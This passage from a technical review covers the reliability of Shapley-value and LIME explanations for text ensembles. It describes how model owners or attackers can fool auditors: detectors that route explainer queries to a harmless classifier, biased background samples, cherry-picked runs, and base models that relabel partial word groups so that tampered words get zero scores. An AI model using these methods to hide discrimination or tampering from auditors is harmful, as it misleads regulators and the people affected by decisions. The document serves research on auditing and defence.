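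Neither study tested a random subspace classifier, and the main experiments used tables with far fewer features than a long text has words. Longer inputs will probably make the ranking less reliable. When Conti and colleagues added features in a simulation while keeping the range of true scores fixed, the reliable part of the ranking became shorter.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines LIME's consistency as the average rank correlation between runs. That correlation covers the whole ranking, so for a 200-word review it can stay high even if the top five words change. An analyst who reads only the top five words needs a measure of how consistent those five are between runs.

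### Better sampling and RoSHAP

Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries. Some researchers have instead tried to choose better samples. Compress then explain (CTE) selects background records that represent the data more closely than a random sample does. In Hwang and colleagues' test on the large credit data set, CTE reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

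Clustering the records and using a summary of each cluster made SHAP much more stable. But on the same data set, between 78% and 90% of the resulting top-three lists, depending on the model, differed substantially from a reference that used all the training data. The summary changes the value function, so the explainer consistently estimates a different quantity. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a similar change to LIME, called DLIME, which replaces random perturbation with clustering. Explanations become repeatable when the randomness is removed, but they can still be inaccurate.

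RoSHAP combines many SHAP runs into one score. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, repeatedly resample the training data, train a new model on each sample and calculate SHAP values for the records left out. They add up the absolute values for each feature and then score the feature as

(1 − P₀) × m² / s

Here P₀ is the proportion of runs in which the feature contributes nothing, m is its median contribution in the other runs, and s is the standard deviation across runs. A feature scores well if it contributes in many runs and its contributions are large and consistent.

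Xiang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 features, of which only ten carried any signal. A single SHAP run ranked four of those ten features in its top ten and gave the strongest one a score of zero, while a single LIME run ranked six in its top ten. RoSHAP ranked seven in its top ten with 1,000 runs and eight with only ten runs.

This is useful for a scientist who wants to know which genes are related to a disease, but it doesn't solve the analyst's problem. RoSHAP measures which features matter across many models that one could have trained, but the analyst has one deployed model and one suspicious text. If the deployed model ignores a strong feature, the correct score for that feature is zero. Retraining would also replace the classifier that the attacker fooled. And RoSHAP adds up contributions over many records, so a word that matters only in the tampered text could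 easily get a low score.

### Choosing a convenient run

Random variation becomes a security problem when the person who runs the explainer has an interest in the result. In the earlier example, a feature with a true Shapley value of 0.2 gets a score of zero in 33% of five-pass runs. A bank that wants to hide its reliance on this feature can run the explainer ten times, with a 98% chance that at least one run gives the feature a zero. The bank can then report that run without departing from the standard method or altering the output.

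*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies how well an auditor could detect this kind of selection. It examines counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision, instead of Shapley values or LIME. The study compared explanations that could mention any feature with explanations that avoided sensitive ones such as sex. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes to the input on average, although one would expect them to need more. The search method stops at the first valid explanation it finds, so restricting it can steer it away from pointless changes. Changing the seed could also alter the explanations as much as the restriction did, and sometimes more. An auditor who sees only the reported explanations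 may therefore be unable to distinguish deliberate selection from chance.

A provider could publish the seed so that the auditor can reproduce the explanation, but this only confirms that the reported run took place. The provider may have tried many other runs and left them out, as Hinns and colleagues note. Publishing the seed also may not make the result reproducible. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for Kernel SHAP's random choice of subsets had no effect when the method sampled only some of the subsets.

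A regulator who fixes the seed in advance stops the bank from choosing among runs, but a public seed helps someone who attacks the input. The attacker can calculate the explanation before submitting the text and keep rewriting until the changed words get low scores in that run. Preventing both kinds of manipulation requires a seed that neither side can choose and that stays unknown until the text arrives.

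*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME. The bank commits to a secret random number in advance, and the customer sends another with the query. Their sum determines LIME's random samples. The bank then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model but doesn't reveal the model. For small neural networks, producing the proof took up to 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Producing a proof for an ensemble would be much harder, because it would have to cover all M × N queries. The proof covers only the calculation, so a correctly executed LIME run can still give a misleading explanation.

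Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of results over several runs instead of a single explanation. For example, the analyst could report how often each word enters the top five, with a confidence interval. After twenty runs, a word that never appeared in the top five could still, at 95% confidence, belong there in up to 14% of runs. The intervals also have to account for the number of words, since about ten of 200 separate 95% intervals would miss the true value on average. A bank can also secretly discard inconvenient runs and report a narrow interval around the result it wants.

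Even a valid interval describes only the random error around the exact score. If an attacker chooses changes that give the tampered words low exact scores, more runs will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong list.

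## How can a Shapley or LIME explanation of an ensemble be manipulated?

Explainers run a model on altered inputs, many of which would never occur in normal use. For example, a loan model may receive an applicant who is 19 years old and has held the same job for 30 years, because the explainer took the age from one record and the job history from another. The model's output for this applicant affects the explanation but no real decision. Anyone who controls how the model treats such inputs can therefore change the explanation without changing the real decisions.

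Under the masked value function, an explainer runs an ensemble's base model on groups of words that are too small to ever count in a real vote. The changed words can therefore get a score of zero even if they decided the vote.

### A classifier that treats artificial inputs differently

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the basic attack on tables of personal data. In its scenario, a company wants to deploy a classifier that discriminates by race or sex, and a regulator will examine it with LIME or SHAP. The company adds a harmless classifier, which uses only irrelevant features, and a detector, which judges whether an input is a real record or an artificial one generated by LIME or SHAP. Real records go to the discriminatory classifier and artificial ones to the harmless classifier. LIME and SHAP then mostly describe the harmless classifier, although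 it decides few or no real cases.

The artificial records that LIME and SHAP create are often easy to recognise because they can break the relationships between features that hold in real data. For tables, LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, while SHAP replaces some features with typical values from other records.

The researchers tried this on three data sets and held out a tenth of each for testing. The discriminatory classifier used only the sensitive feature, so a correct explanation would always rank that feature first. The table shows the results when the harmless classifier used one irrelevant feature.

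| Data set | Sensitive feature | Sensitive feature lost first place in LIME | Sensitive feature lost first place in SHAP | Real decisions unchanged in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

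The attack fooled SHAP less often when the harmless classifier used two irrelevant features, succeeding on 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which fixes the sum of the scores. When no single feature accounts for that sum, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several features, including the sensitive one.

The last column shows how well the attack preserved the discriminatory classifier's decisions on real records. The LIME version reproduced them on every test record, but the SHAP version misclassified some real records as artificial and gave them the harmless classifier's answer. How often this happens seems to depend on the implementation. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) ran the SHAP attack on Communities and Crime, and 97–99% of decisions on real records stayed the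 same, compared with 75% in the original experiment.

Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's accuracy on COMPAS. They measured it by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most artificial records and raises few false alarms. LIME was very vulnerable once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but it failed more gradually. Only a very accurate detector hid race from SHAP completely. An attack built for LIME did not work against SHAP. Changing the width of LIME's weighting or the number of clusters in SHAP's background data made little difference.

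These experiments used small tables, the default explainers of the time, and a model built by a dishonest owner. They don't measure how often an ordinary model leads to a misleading explanation by accident. But LIME and Kernel SHAP still use inputs outside the normal data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the attack to those inputs.

### Choosing the background data

A company can also manipulate SHAP without changing the model, because it may supply the background records used in an audit. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know why a model favours one group over another. The auditor already has the model's outputs for all the company's records, but for privacy reasons gets the full details of only a sample. The company is supposed to draw this sample at random.

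The company gives some records a higher chance of selection than others. It sets these probabilities to make the sensitive feature's score as small as possible while keeping the model's outputs on the sample close to its outputs on all the records. The auditor then runs SHAP on the sample and produces the misleading explanation themselves.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200 records. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's score by about 90% on COMPAS and on a data set of bank customers, and by about 50% on Communities and Crime and on a data set of incomes. In one example from the income data, sex had the most negative score before the attack and the sixth most negative after it. The auditor used two statistical tests to compare the outputs on the sample with the outputs on all records, and consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

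Drawing many random samples and keeping the most convenient one worked less well than the attack in the same amount of time, because scores from random samples cluster around the true value. The attack hides only one sensitive feature, and it applies to the versions of SHAP that ignore correlations when they fill in missing features. It also depends on the company controlling the sample, so an auditor who could draw the records independently would prevent it.

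*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that the company can also lower a feature's reported importance by changing how it encodes the feature, such as how it groups ages or races. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) proves that exact Shapley values are vulnerable to an attack that shuffles a model's outputs, because averaging can cancel out the shuffling. Practical SHAP estimates can detect this attack, though *The Unseen Hand* (2026) notes that their success varies.

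If an ensemble's explainer always replaces a missing word with the same mask token, biased background data is less of a concern because there is no background sample to bias. The attack by Slack and colleagues transfers to this setting much more easily.

### Defences

If artificial inputs looked exactly like real ones, a detector could not tell them apart. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) therefore replaced the explainers' sampling with generators that imitate the training data, including the relationships between features. They let the attacker use the same generators, which makes the test more realistic.

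Two of the three generators made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many of the 100 features in that data set are shares of a population, which have to add up to one. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think their generators missed such constraints while the attacker's detector learned them. SHAP improved too, but less than LIME. The new sampling also considerably changed LIME's explanations of models that contained no attack.

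Carmichael and Scheirer tried to detect the deception instead. Their method compares the model's labels for artificial inputs with its labels for similar real records, and many surprising labels suggest an attack. On the same three data sets, it caught every attack without a false alarm when the threshold was between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP, or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. An auditor has to choose the threshold before knowing which models are dishonest, and the range for LIME leaves almost no room for error. A companion method discards suspicious inputs and draws new ones before computing the explanation. On COMPAS, this returned race to the top features.

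Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly the same results as Slack and colleagues. As the attacker's detector improves, SHAP starts to fail earlier than LIME but fails more gradually, so they combined the two by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

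This result is weaker than it may appear, because the attacker targeted LIME or SHAP and not the combination. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector built for SHLIME, and that they have not checked how well SHLIME explains models in general. Multiplying the scores also lets an attacker who completely fools one explainer erase a feature, because the product is zero if either score is zero. In one COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed race's LIME coefficient from −0.42 to 0.0, so the product would be zero whatever the SHAP score. The product also loses the sign when both scores are negative, because it becomes positive.

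A more fundamental approach is to change the value function so that unrealistic inputs count less. One candidate is Lundberg and Lee's value function, which averages the model's output over real inputs that have the same values for the features in S. But Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) show in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that an attacker can manipulate this average too, by changing the model only where data are sparse. They propose multiplying the model's output by the input's probability density, which gives rare inputs little influence.

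Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that multiplying the model's output by the data density explains the product instead of the model. Their counterexample has two independent, normally distributed features and the model exp(x₁²/2), which depends only on x₁. The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels out of the product and gets a score of zero. They also criticise the average over real inputs, because it can give two correlated features similar scores when the model uses only one of them.

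Taufiq and colleagues propose averaging the model's output only over a chosen region of valid inputs. For a table of loan applicants, someone has to decide where that region ends, usually with a trained classifier that can make mistakes. The region is simple to define for an ensemble, because a valid input to the base model has exactly k unmasked features.

### Partial groups

The masked value function ignores this boundary and gives the base model partial groups, which have fewer than k unmasked words. Most groups are partial. One pass of permutation sampling uses every number of unmasked words from 0 to d once, and the average proportion of full groups over the pass is 1/(k + 1). This means one in five groups is full with four words per group, and one in 41 with 40 words per group, as in the earlier example of a 200-word review.

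The Shapley axioms make it possible to work out exactly how much these groups matter. Let h be 1 if the base model outputs the label in question and 0 if it does not. When only the words in S are present, the base model receives the words that are in both the group G and S. The masked value function is therefore

v(S) = average over all groups G of h(G ∩ S)

By linearity, the Shapley value of an average is the average of the Shapley values, so

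φᵢ = average over all groups G of φᵢ(G)

Here φᵢ(G) is the word's Shapley value in a game whose only players are the words in G. If the word is not in G, it does not affect the game, so its value is zero by the dummy axiom.

A game with four players has 16 sets of players, so each four-word group requires 16 labels from the base model. Only the label for the full group enters the vote. By efficiency, the four scores add up to h(G) − h(blank text), but how that total is split among the words depends on the labels for partial groups. The 20-word text has 4,845 full groups and 1,351 smaller ones, including the blank text. Someone who controls the base model could change the labels of all 1,351 smaller groups and redistribute the scores without changing any vote share, ensemble label or prediction certificate.

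In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, the company needed a detector to tell the explainer's queries from real inputs, and the detector's mistakes changed up to a quarter of real decisions in the SHAP attack. With an ensemble of this kind, counting the masks perfectly separates normal use from partial groups, so the company can hide something from the explainer without changing any real decisions.

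### An example with four words

A text consists of the words u, v, a and b, and the ensemble votes over groups of three words. An attacker has changed u. The base model outputs the new label for a full group only if it contains u, and for a partial group only if it contains the unchanged word v. Three of the four full groups contain u and get the new label, so the new label wins with a vote share of 0.75, entirely because of the changed word.

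The Shapley values for the new label can be worked out one group at a time:

| Group | New label? | u | v | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, v, a | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u, v, b | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u, a, b | yes | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| v, a, b | no | 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.083** | **0.667** | **0** | **0** |

In the group u, v, a, the new label appears as soon as v arrives and stays no matter which words follow, so v gets all the credit. The same happens in u, v, b. In u, a, b, no partial group contains v, so the new label appears only when the last word arrives. Each word is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit.

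The group v, a, b does not vote for the new label, but v still gets credit there. If v is added first or second, the new label appears, and the last word added then removes it. If v is added last, the label does not change. So v scores 2/3, while a and b each score −1/3 because each removes the label in a third of the orders.

An analyst who reads only the top word sees v, which scores eight times as high as u. The scores add up to 0.75, as efficiency requires, and satisfy the other axioms, so they are correct Shapley values for the masked value function. But most of the labels used to compute them come from groups that never voted. Under the redrawn value function, which uses only full groups, u would rank first.

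### LIME and sparse variants

LIME fits a linear model to the same vote shares, so it has the same problem. Many of its variants keep only a few words, and its weighting reduces the influence of very short groups but does not remove partial groups. Even when a variant masks only one word, the vote can change only in groups that contain that word, and the masking makes all of those groups partial. Any difference in the vote between the variant and the original therefore depends entirely on how the base model treats partial groups.

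In the four-word example, masking only u reduces the vote share from 0.75 to 0.5, masking only v reduces it to 0.25, and masking only a or b leaves it unchanged. Suppose LIME uses all 16 variants and the same kind of weighting as in the two-word review: 1 for the full text, 1/2 with one word missing, 1/16 with two missing and so on. The coefficients are then about 0.55 for v, 0.20 for u and zero for a and b.

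No other weighting that depends only on the number of missing words would put u first, because the coefficient of v is always at least 0.5 and that of u is at most 0.25. The coefficient of u reaches 0.25 when LIME uses only the original text and variants with one word missing.

The result depends on how LIME removes words. If LIME deletes them and the ensemble draws k words from the shorter text, each group has k words until fewer than k remain. But many text ensembles mask a fixed percentage of the words instead. At 80% masking, the base model receives groups of four words from a 20-word text but groups of two from a ten-word variant, even though LIME has not masked anything.

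### Why there can be no general guarantee

In the four-word example, the changed word still ranks second, so a list of the top two words would include it. In a larger example, an attacker can hide every changed word. Suppose the attacker changes three words of the 20-word text, and every group containing a changed word switches to "harmless" while the other groups stay "harmful". "Harmless" then wins with a vote share of 0.509, the fraction of groups that contain a changed word.

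Suppose that the base model labels a partial group "harmless" whenever it contains at least one of the 17 unchanged words, and "harmful" otherwise. Every group of four includes at least one unchanged word. In a group that also includes a changed word, the label becomes "harmless" when the first unchanged word is added and stays that way. Adding a changed word never affects the label, so each changed word scores exactly zero. In a group of four unchanged words, the scores are equal by symmetry and add up to zero, so they are all zero. The 17 unchanged words therefore split the 0.509 equally and score about 0.03 each.

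All 17 unchanged words now rank above the three that the attacker changed, so a top-17 list would contain none of the changed words. A top-18 list would contain at least one, but so would any 18 of the 20 words. Without an assumption about partial groups, no proof can guarantee more for masked Shapley values than for an arbitrary list of the same length.

This would change if we assumed that the base model gives every partial group the same label. The total for each full group would then be split equally among its words, and the ranking would depend only on the votes. In the 20-word example, if that label were "harmful", each changed word would score 0.05 and each unchanged word about 0.021, so the three changed words would rank highest. This assumption is too strong for a real text classifier, since three words are often enough to show what a text is about. A weaker assumption might still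 limit how far the partial groups can distort the ranking.

### Would an ordinary model behave this way?

The examples use base models chosen to mislead the explainer, so they don't show that ordinary models behave this way. A model trained on heavily masked text will probably treat many three-word groups much like four-word groups. With 40 words per group, losing one or two may hardly matter. But a model trained on groups of one size may not label much smaller groups sensibly. RanMASK's accuracy on film reviews fell to chance when it masked 90% of the words, so labels for very sparse groups may be close to arbitrary. These would add noise to the ranking but not necessarily favour the attacker.

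The danger also depends on who the attacker is. A dishonest owner, or possibly someone who poisons the training data, could influence how the base model labels partial groups. Someone who only edits the text has much less control, because partial groups made up of unchanged words keep their original labels. This attacker would need replacement words that change the labels of full groups but have little effect in smaller ones. Such words may exist for some texts, but none of the attacks described here was tested on a random subspace classifier. Wang and Jia's comparison with Shapley values and LIME does not settle the question either, because it bypasses the vote.

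An analyst with access to the base model can check for the problem directly. Every three-word group in the 20-word text is part of 17 full groups. If the base model often gives a three-word group one label and nearly all 17 of its full groups the other, the explanation depends heavily on labels that are never counted in a vote. That would be a good reason to distrust the scores, though not proof of manipulation, since a model that hasn't been manipulated may also change its label when "not" is added to "good".

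Ensembles that mask each word independently are less vulnerable to manipulation, because the groups of words they keep vary in size even in normal use. If such an ensemble keeps each of 20 words with probability 0.2, about 41% of its groups have fewer than four words. An owner who changed the labels for those groups would also change the ensemble's vote.

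## What do existing robustness certificates for explanations guarantee?

Some theorems limit how far an explanation's scores can move when someone alters the input, and some of these limits apply to Shapley values. Other theorems guarantee that a model's predicted label stays the same when someone adds features to the ones the explanation selected. Researchers call both properties "stability", although an attacker who rewrites words threatens them in different ways.

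### Limits on how far the scores move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study explainers that remove features and combine the model's outputs. These include Shapley values, LIME and RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random subsets that contain it. They assume that the model is L-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. For Shapley values they then prove that

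‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of all d scores for input x, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance. For RISE the factor is √d instead of 2√d, and for LIME it depends on the implementation.

The proof has two steps. First, if the explainer fills in missing features the same way for both inputs, removing features cannot make the model more sensitive, so the limit L still holds for every output. Second, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of these outputs, with positive weights that add to 1 and negative weights that add to −1. If no output changes by more than some amount, no Shapley value can change by more than twice that amount, and combining the d Shapley values gives the factor 2√d.

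Gradient-based explanations need the stronger assumption that the gradient itself doesn't change too quickly. Many networks violate this assumption. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, the output of a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges, so a tiny change to the input can alter the explanation a lot while barely changing the output.

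Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an explanation can change when the model changes. If the explainer fills in missing features with fixed or independently drawn values, the limit depends on how much two models disagree on any input, including the unrealistic ones that Slack and colleagues exploited. If the explainer draws the missing features from their distribution given the features present, only disagreement on realistic inputs counts. Even a very rare input counts in full, so this limit is compatible with the attack by Yeh and colleagues, which changes the model where data are sparse. Drawing features this way also weakens the limit for changes to the input, because the replacement values can now change along with the input.

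Weight decay penalises large weights and so tends to reduce L. In experiments on wine-quality data and MNIST, training with weight decay made Shapley values more robust. Lin and colleagues describe their limits as conservative because L has to hold for every input.

Their theorem for input changes does not directly cover an ensemble that counts labels, because a base model whose output jumps between labels isn't Lipschitz and there is no obvious sense in which a word is a small distance from its replacement. But the second step of the proof needs only a limit on how far the outputs move. Under the masked value function, changing one word of the 20-word text affects a fifth of the groups, so no vote share can move by more than 0.2, whichever words are present. Therefore no Shapley value can move by more than 0.4, and the whole list can move by at most 2√20 × 0.2, or about 1.79. However, any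 two lists of scores for this ensemble satisfy these bounds, because each word belongs to only a fifth of the groups and its score always lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

### Certifying single pixels

One number for a whole explanation hides which parts of it are reliable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They make no assumption about the classifier and instead modify the explainer. Their method adds random noise to the image, runs the explainer, and marks the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. It repeats this for 100 noisy copies. If a pixel's probability of getting a particular mark is above a threshold τ, the pixel provably keeps that mark for every image within a distance of

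R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The default settings are σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, so R is about 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10. The method abstains on pixels it cannot certify. Because the probabilities are estimates, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

A distance of 0.10 is very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes the image by a distance of √3, or about 1.73. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image can alter each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step, where a step is 1/255. The certificate is meant for changes that people cannot see, and it doesn't cover an attacker who replaces whole words or inserts a visible patch.

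Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers with 100 images. RISE and LRP, which traces the output backwards through the network's layers, had the best balance of robustness and accuracy. The results also show that a robust explanation can be uninformative. Two gradient-based methods, applied to the network's last layer, produced an almost constant grid pattern that was easy to certify. To check whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they put four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid. The two methods did no better than chance at finding the image of the class being explained.

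The proof does not depend on the classifier's label. If a change smaller than R flips the label, the certified pixels still keep their marks, which is what an attacker who wants to preserve the explanation needs. The limit on input changes that Lin and colleagues prove also holds for any one label's scores, whether or not the predicted label changes. Wang and Jia list both papers among theory that is largely restricted to prediction-preserving attacks. This is a fair description of the papers' purpose, but their theorems also cover attacks that change the label, though this doesn't help the analyst.

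*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that the usual robustness measures largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so they may attribute to the explainer a change that came from the network. The paper proposes a new definition of similar inputs and a metric meant to separate the explainer's effects from the network's.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) find that ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent can also make explanations steadier, with almost no overhead. They prove that this benefit often doesn't carry over to explanations based on softmax attention, in which a model's attention weights must add up to one. Replacing softmax with another kind of attention restored the benefit. This helps defend against attackers who want to disrupt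 explanations, but an analyst with one suspicious text needs a limit that holds for that text.

### Labels that survive extra features

The second meaning of stability treats an explanation as a selection of features, such as the top quarter. Xue, Alur and Wong, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, mask every feature outside the selection. The explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if restoring any r or fewer masked features leaves the label unchanged. It is decrementally stable with radius r if removing any r or fewer unselected features from the full input leaves the label unchanged. Unmasked features keep their original values, so neither definition covers an attacker who changes those values.

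Checking every combination is usually impractical, so Xue and colleagues modify the classifier. Multiplicative Smoothing, or MuS, averages the model's outputs over random masks, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. Adding or removing one feature can matter only in the masks that keep it, so no output can move by more than λ. The leading label might lose λ while the runner-up gains λ, and the radius is therefore

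r = (leading output − runner-up's output) / 2λ

For incremental stability the outputs come from the selected features alone, and for decremental stability from the full input.

The proof doesn't require the mask to keep or drop features independently, so it applies to a random subspace classifier under the masked value function, with λ = k/d. For the 20-word text with vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, λ is 0.2 and the radius is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so masking any two unselected words cannot change the label. The prediction certificate already guarantees this, since it covers attackers who replace words with masks, and it can guarantee slightly more. With vote shares of 0.875 and 0.125, the MuS formula gives 1.875, which covers one word, but the prediction certificate covers two, because 0.875 − 0.368 is still above a half. MuS adds the effects of the two words separately, so it double-counts groups that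 contain both.

Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.25, the guarantee covers at most two features. A smaller λ allows a larger radius but hides more of the input and lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet50, an older image network. Xue and colleagues tested this on images divided into 64 patches and on tweets. The guarantees seem conservative, because when the researchers searched for additions or removals that changed the label of an image, the explanation often withstood changes to as much as half of the input. They also found a way to choose 64 masks that give an exact average, which removes sampling error.

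Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the all-or-nothing definition with a stability rate. This is the probability that the label survives when one adds a random set of up to r features. Estimating it requires no smoothing and no assumption about the model. One tests N random additions and counts how often the label stays the same. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

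N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives 738 tests, however many features the input has. If the model is an ensemble that draws 1,000 groups per vote, the same estimate takes 738,000 queries.

A stability rate close to 1 still allows some additions to change the label. Suppose the explanation selects 5 of a text's 20 words, and up to three of the other 15 can be added to the selection. There are 576 possible additions, including the empty one. If all 59 random tests preserve the label, Jin and colleagues' theorem gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions would change it. But if exactly one of the 576 additions changes the label, 59 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. For a text this short, it would be better to test all 576 additions.

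On images, LIME and SHAP selections had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones, and all of them beat random selections. On tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate and reduced accuracy only slightly. Jin and colleagues explain this by decomposing the model's output into the effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on. Random masking multiplies the effect of a combination of m features by λᵐ, so it suppresses large combinations most. This is also why the word "not" hardly affected the ensemble in the earlier example.

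Neither kind of selection guarantee requires the selected features to include the changed ones. In the earlier example of an attack on masked Shapley values, the attacker changed three words and all three scored zero, so any five of the other 17 words could form the top-5 list. If an analyst keeps only those five and masks the rest, 3,475 of the 4,845 groups still vote "harmless". The vote shares are 0.717 and 0.283, so the MuS radius is 0.434/0.4, or just over 1. The list would reproduce the wrong label, provably withstand the addition of any one word, and contain none of the words the attacker changed.

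### What the ensemble's own randomness gives

A random subspace classifier needs no extra noise or smoothing to have stable Shapley values. Under the masked value function, each group is a separate small game, and a word's score depends only on the groups that contain it. A group's game changes only if the group contains a changed word, so an attacker can affect the score of an unchanged word only through groups that contain both that word and a changed one. Wang and Jia use the same observation about shared groups in their detection proof.

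Within one group a score lies between −1 and 1, so it can move by at most 2. This gives

|change in φᵢ| ≤ 2 × P(a group contains i and at least one changed feature)

In the 20-word text with one changed word, 153 of the 4,845 groups contain both that word and a given unchanged word, so the probability is 0.032 and the limit is 0.063. For the changed word, all groups that contain it are relevant, so the limit is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

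The limit of 0.4 is again the full range of possible scores, but a closer look at the orders in which words arrive improves both numbers. In half of the orders, the unchanged word arrives before the changed one. Its contribution then depends only on sets of words that the attacker hasn't touched, so it stays the same. This halves the limit for an unchanged word to 0.032. The changed word's contribution is the output just after it arrives minus the output just before, and the attacker can influence only the output after. This halves the limit for the changed word to 0.2. The same reasoning works for more changes:

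| Changed words | Groups with a given unchanged word and a changed one | Simple limit for an unchanged word | Largest possible move, unchanged word | Largest possible move, changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 289 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 409 | 0.169 | 0.088 | 0.230 |

Some base models reach the bounds in the last two columns, so these bounds cannot be improved without an assumption about the base model. When one word changes, they limit how far the whole list can move to about 0.24, compared with 1.79 from the general argument.

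So exact Shapley values of an ensemble have a stability guarantee, which holds for every base model and every choice of replacement words, provided that the attacker changes only the input. The guarantee is not very strong. The scores of 20 words add up to at most 1, so the average is at most 0.05, and a change of 0.032 can easily reorder words with similar scores. The guarantee is weaker for longer texts at the same masking rate. With 200 words and 40 per group, one changed word can move any other word's score by up to 0.039, while the average score is at most 0.005. The limit applies to exact scores, so an explainer that estimates them by sampling adds its own error.

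The redrawn value function gives less stability. When the ensemble draws only from the words present, removing a word changes how much every remaining group counts. For the 20-word text, each group that votes for a label adds 1.76/4,845 to the score of every word in it and subtracts 0.38/4,845 from the score of every other word. An attacker who changes one word can influence the 153 groups that contain both it and a given unchanged word, and the 816 groups that contain it but not the unchanged word. Together they can move the unchanged word's score by

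(153 × 1.76 + 816 × 0.38) / 4,845 ≈ 0.12

This is almost four times the limit under the masked value function. The changed word's own attribution can move by up to 0.35. Yet in the earlier four-word example, the less stable explanation was more useful for finding the attacker's change, because the redrawn value function ranked the changed word first and the masked one did not.

### Why limited movement does not expose the attacker

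Any upper limit on how much a score can change also allows the score to stay the same. So if a changed word had a low score for the new label before the attack, it may still have that low score afterwards.

Efficiency forces the scores to rise in total when the vote share rises, but it doesn't force the scores of the changed words to rise. Suppose an attacker changes three words of the 20-word text and raises the vote share of "harmless" from 0.1 to just over 0.5. The scores for "harmless" must then rise by at least 0.4 in total. The limits allow the score of each of the 17 unchanged words to rise by up to 0.088, or about 1.49 altogether, so the unchanged words could account for the whole increase.

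The same is true whenever each group has two or more words. When the attacker changes one word, the vote share can rise by at most k/d, and the unchanged words can together account for up to k(k − 1)/d, which is at least as large if k ≥ 2. The limits therefore never require the changed word to take any of the increase. When k = 1, each word votes alone and the changed word must take the full increase, but a classifier that sees one word at a time would rarely be useful.

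The example in which all three changed words score zero shows that an attack can succeed well within these limits. Suppose every full group voted "harmful" before the attack and the partial groups already had the labels they have afterwards. Each of the three words then scored −0.05 for "harmless", and each of the other 17 scored about 0.009. After the attack, the three changed words score zero, a change of 0.05 where the limit is 0.23. The others score about 0.03, a change of 0.021 where the limit is 0.088. The label has flipped, and the changed words are still at the bottom of the ranking for "harmless".

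These limits compare scores for the same label before and after the attack, but the analyst sees the scores for whichever label the ensemble predicts. With two labels, the ranking can reverse when the prediction flips, so the stability guarantee doesn't ensure that the list the analyst sees will resemble the one from before the attack or contain the changed words.

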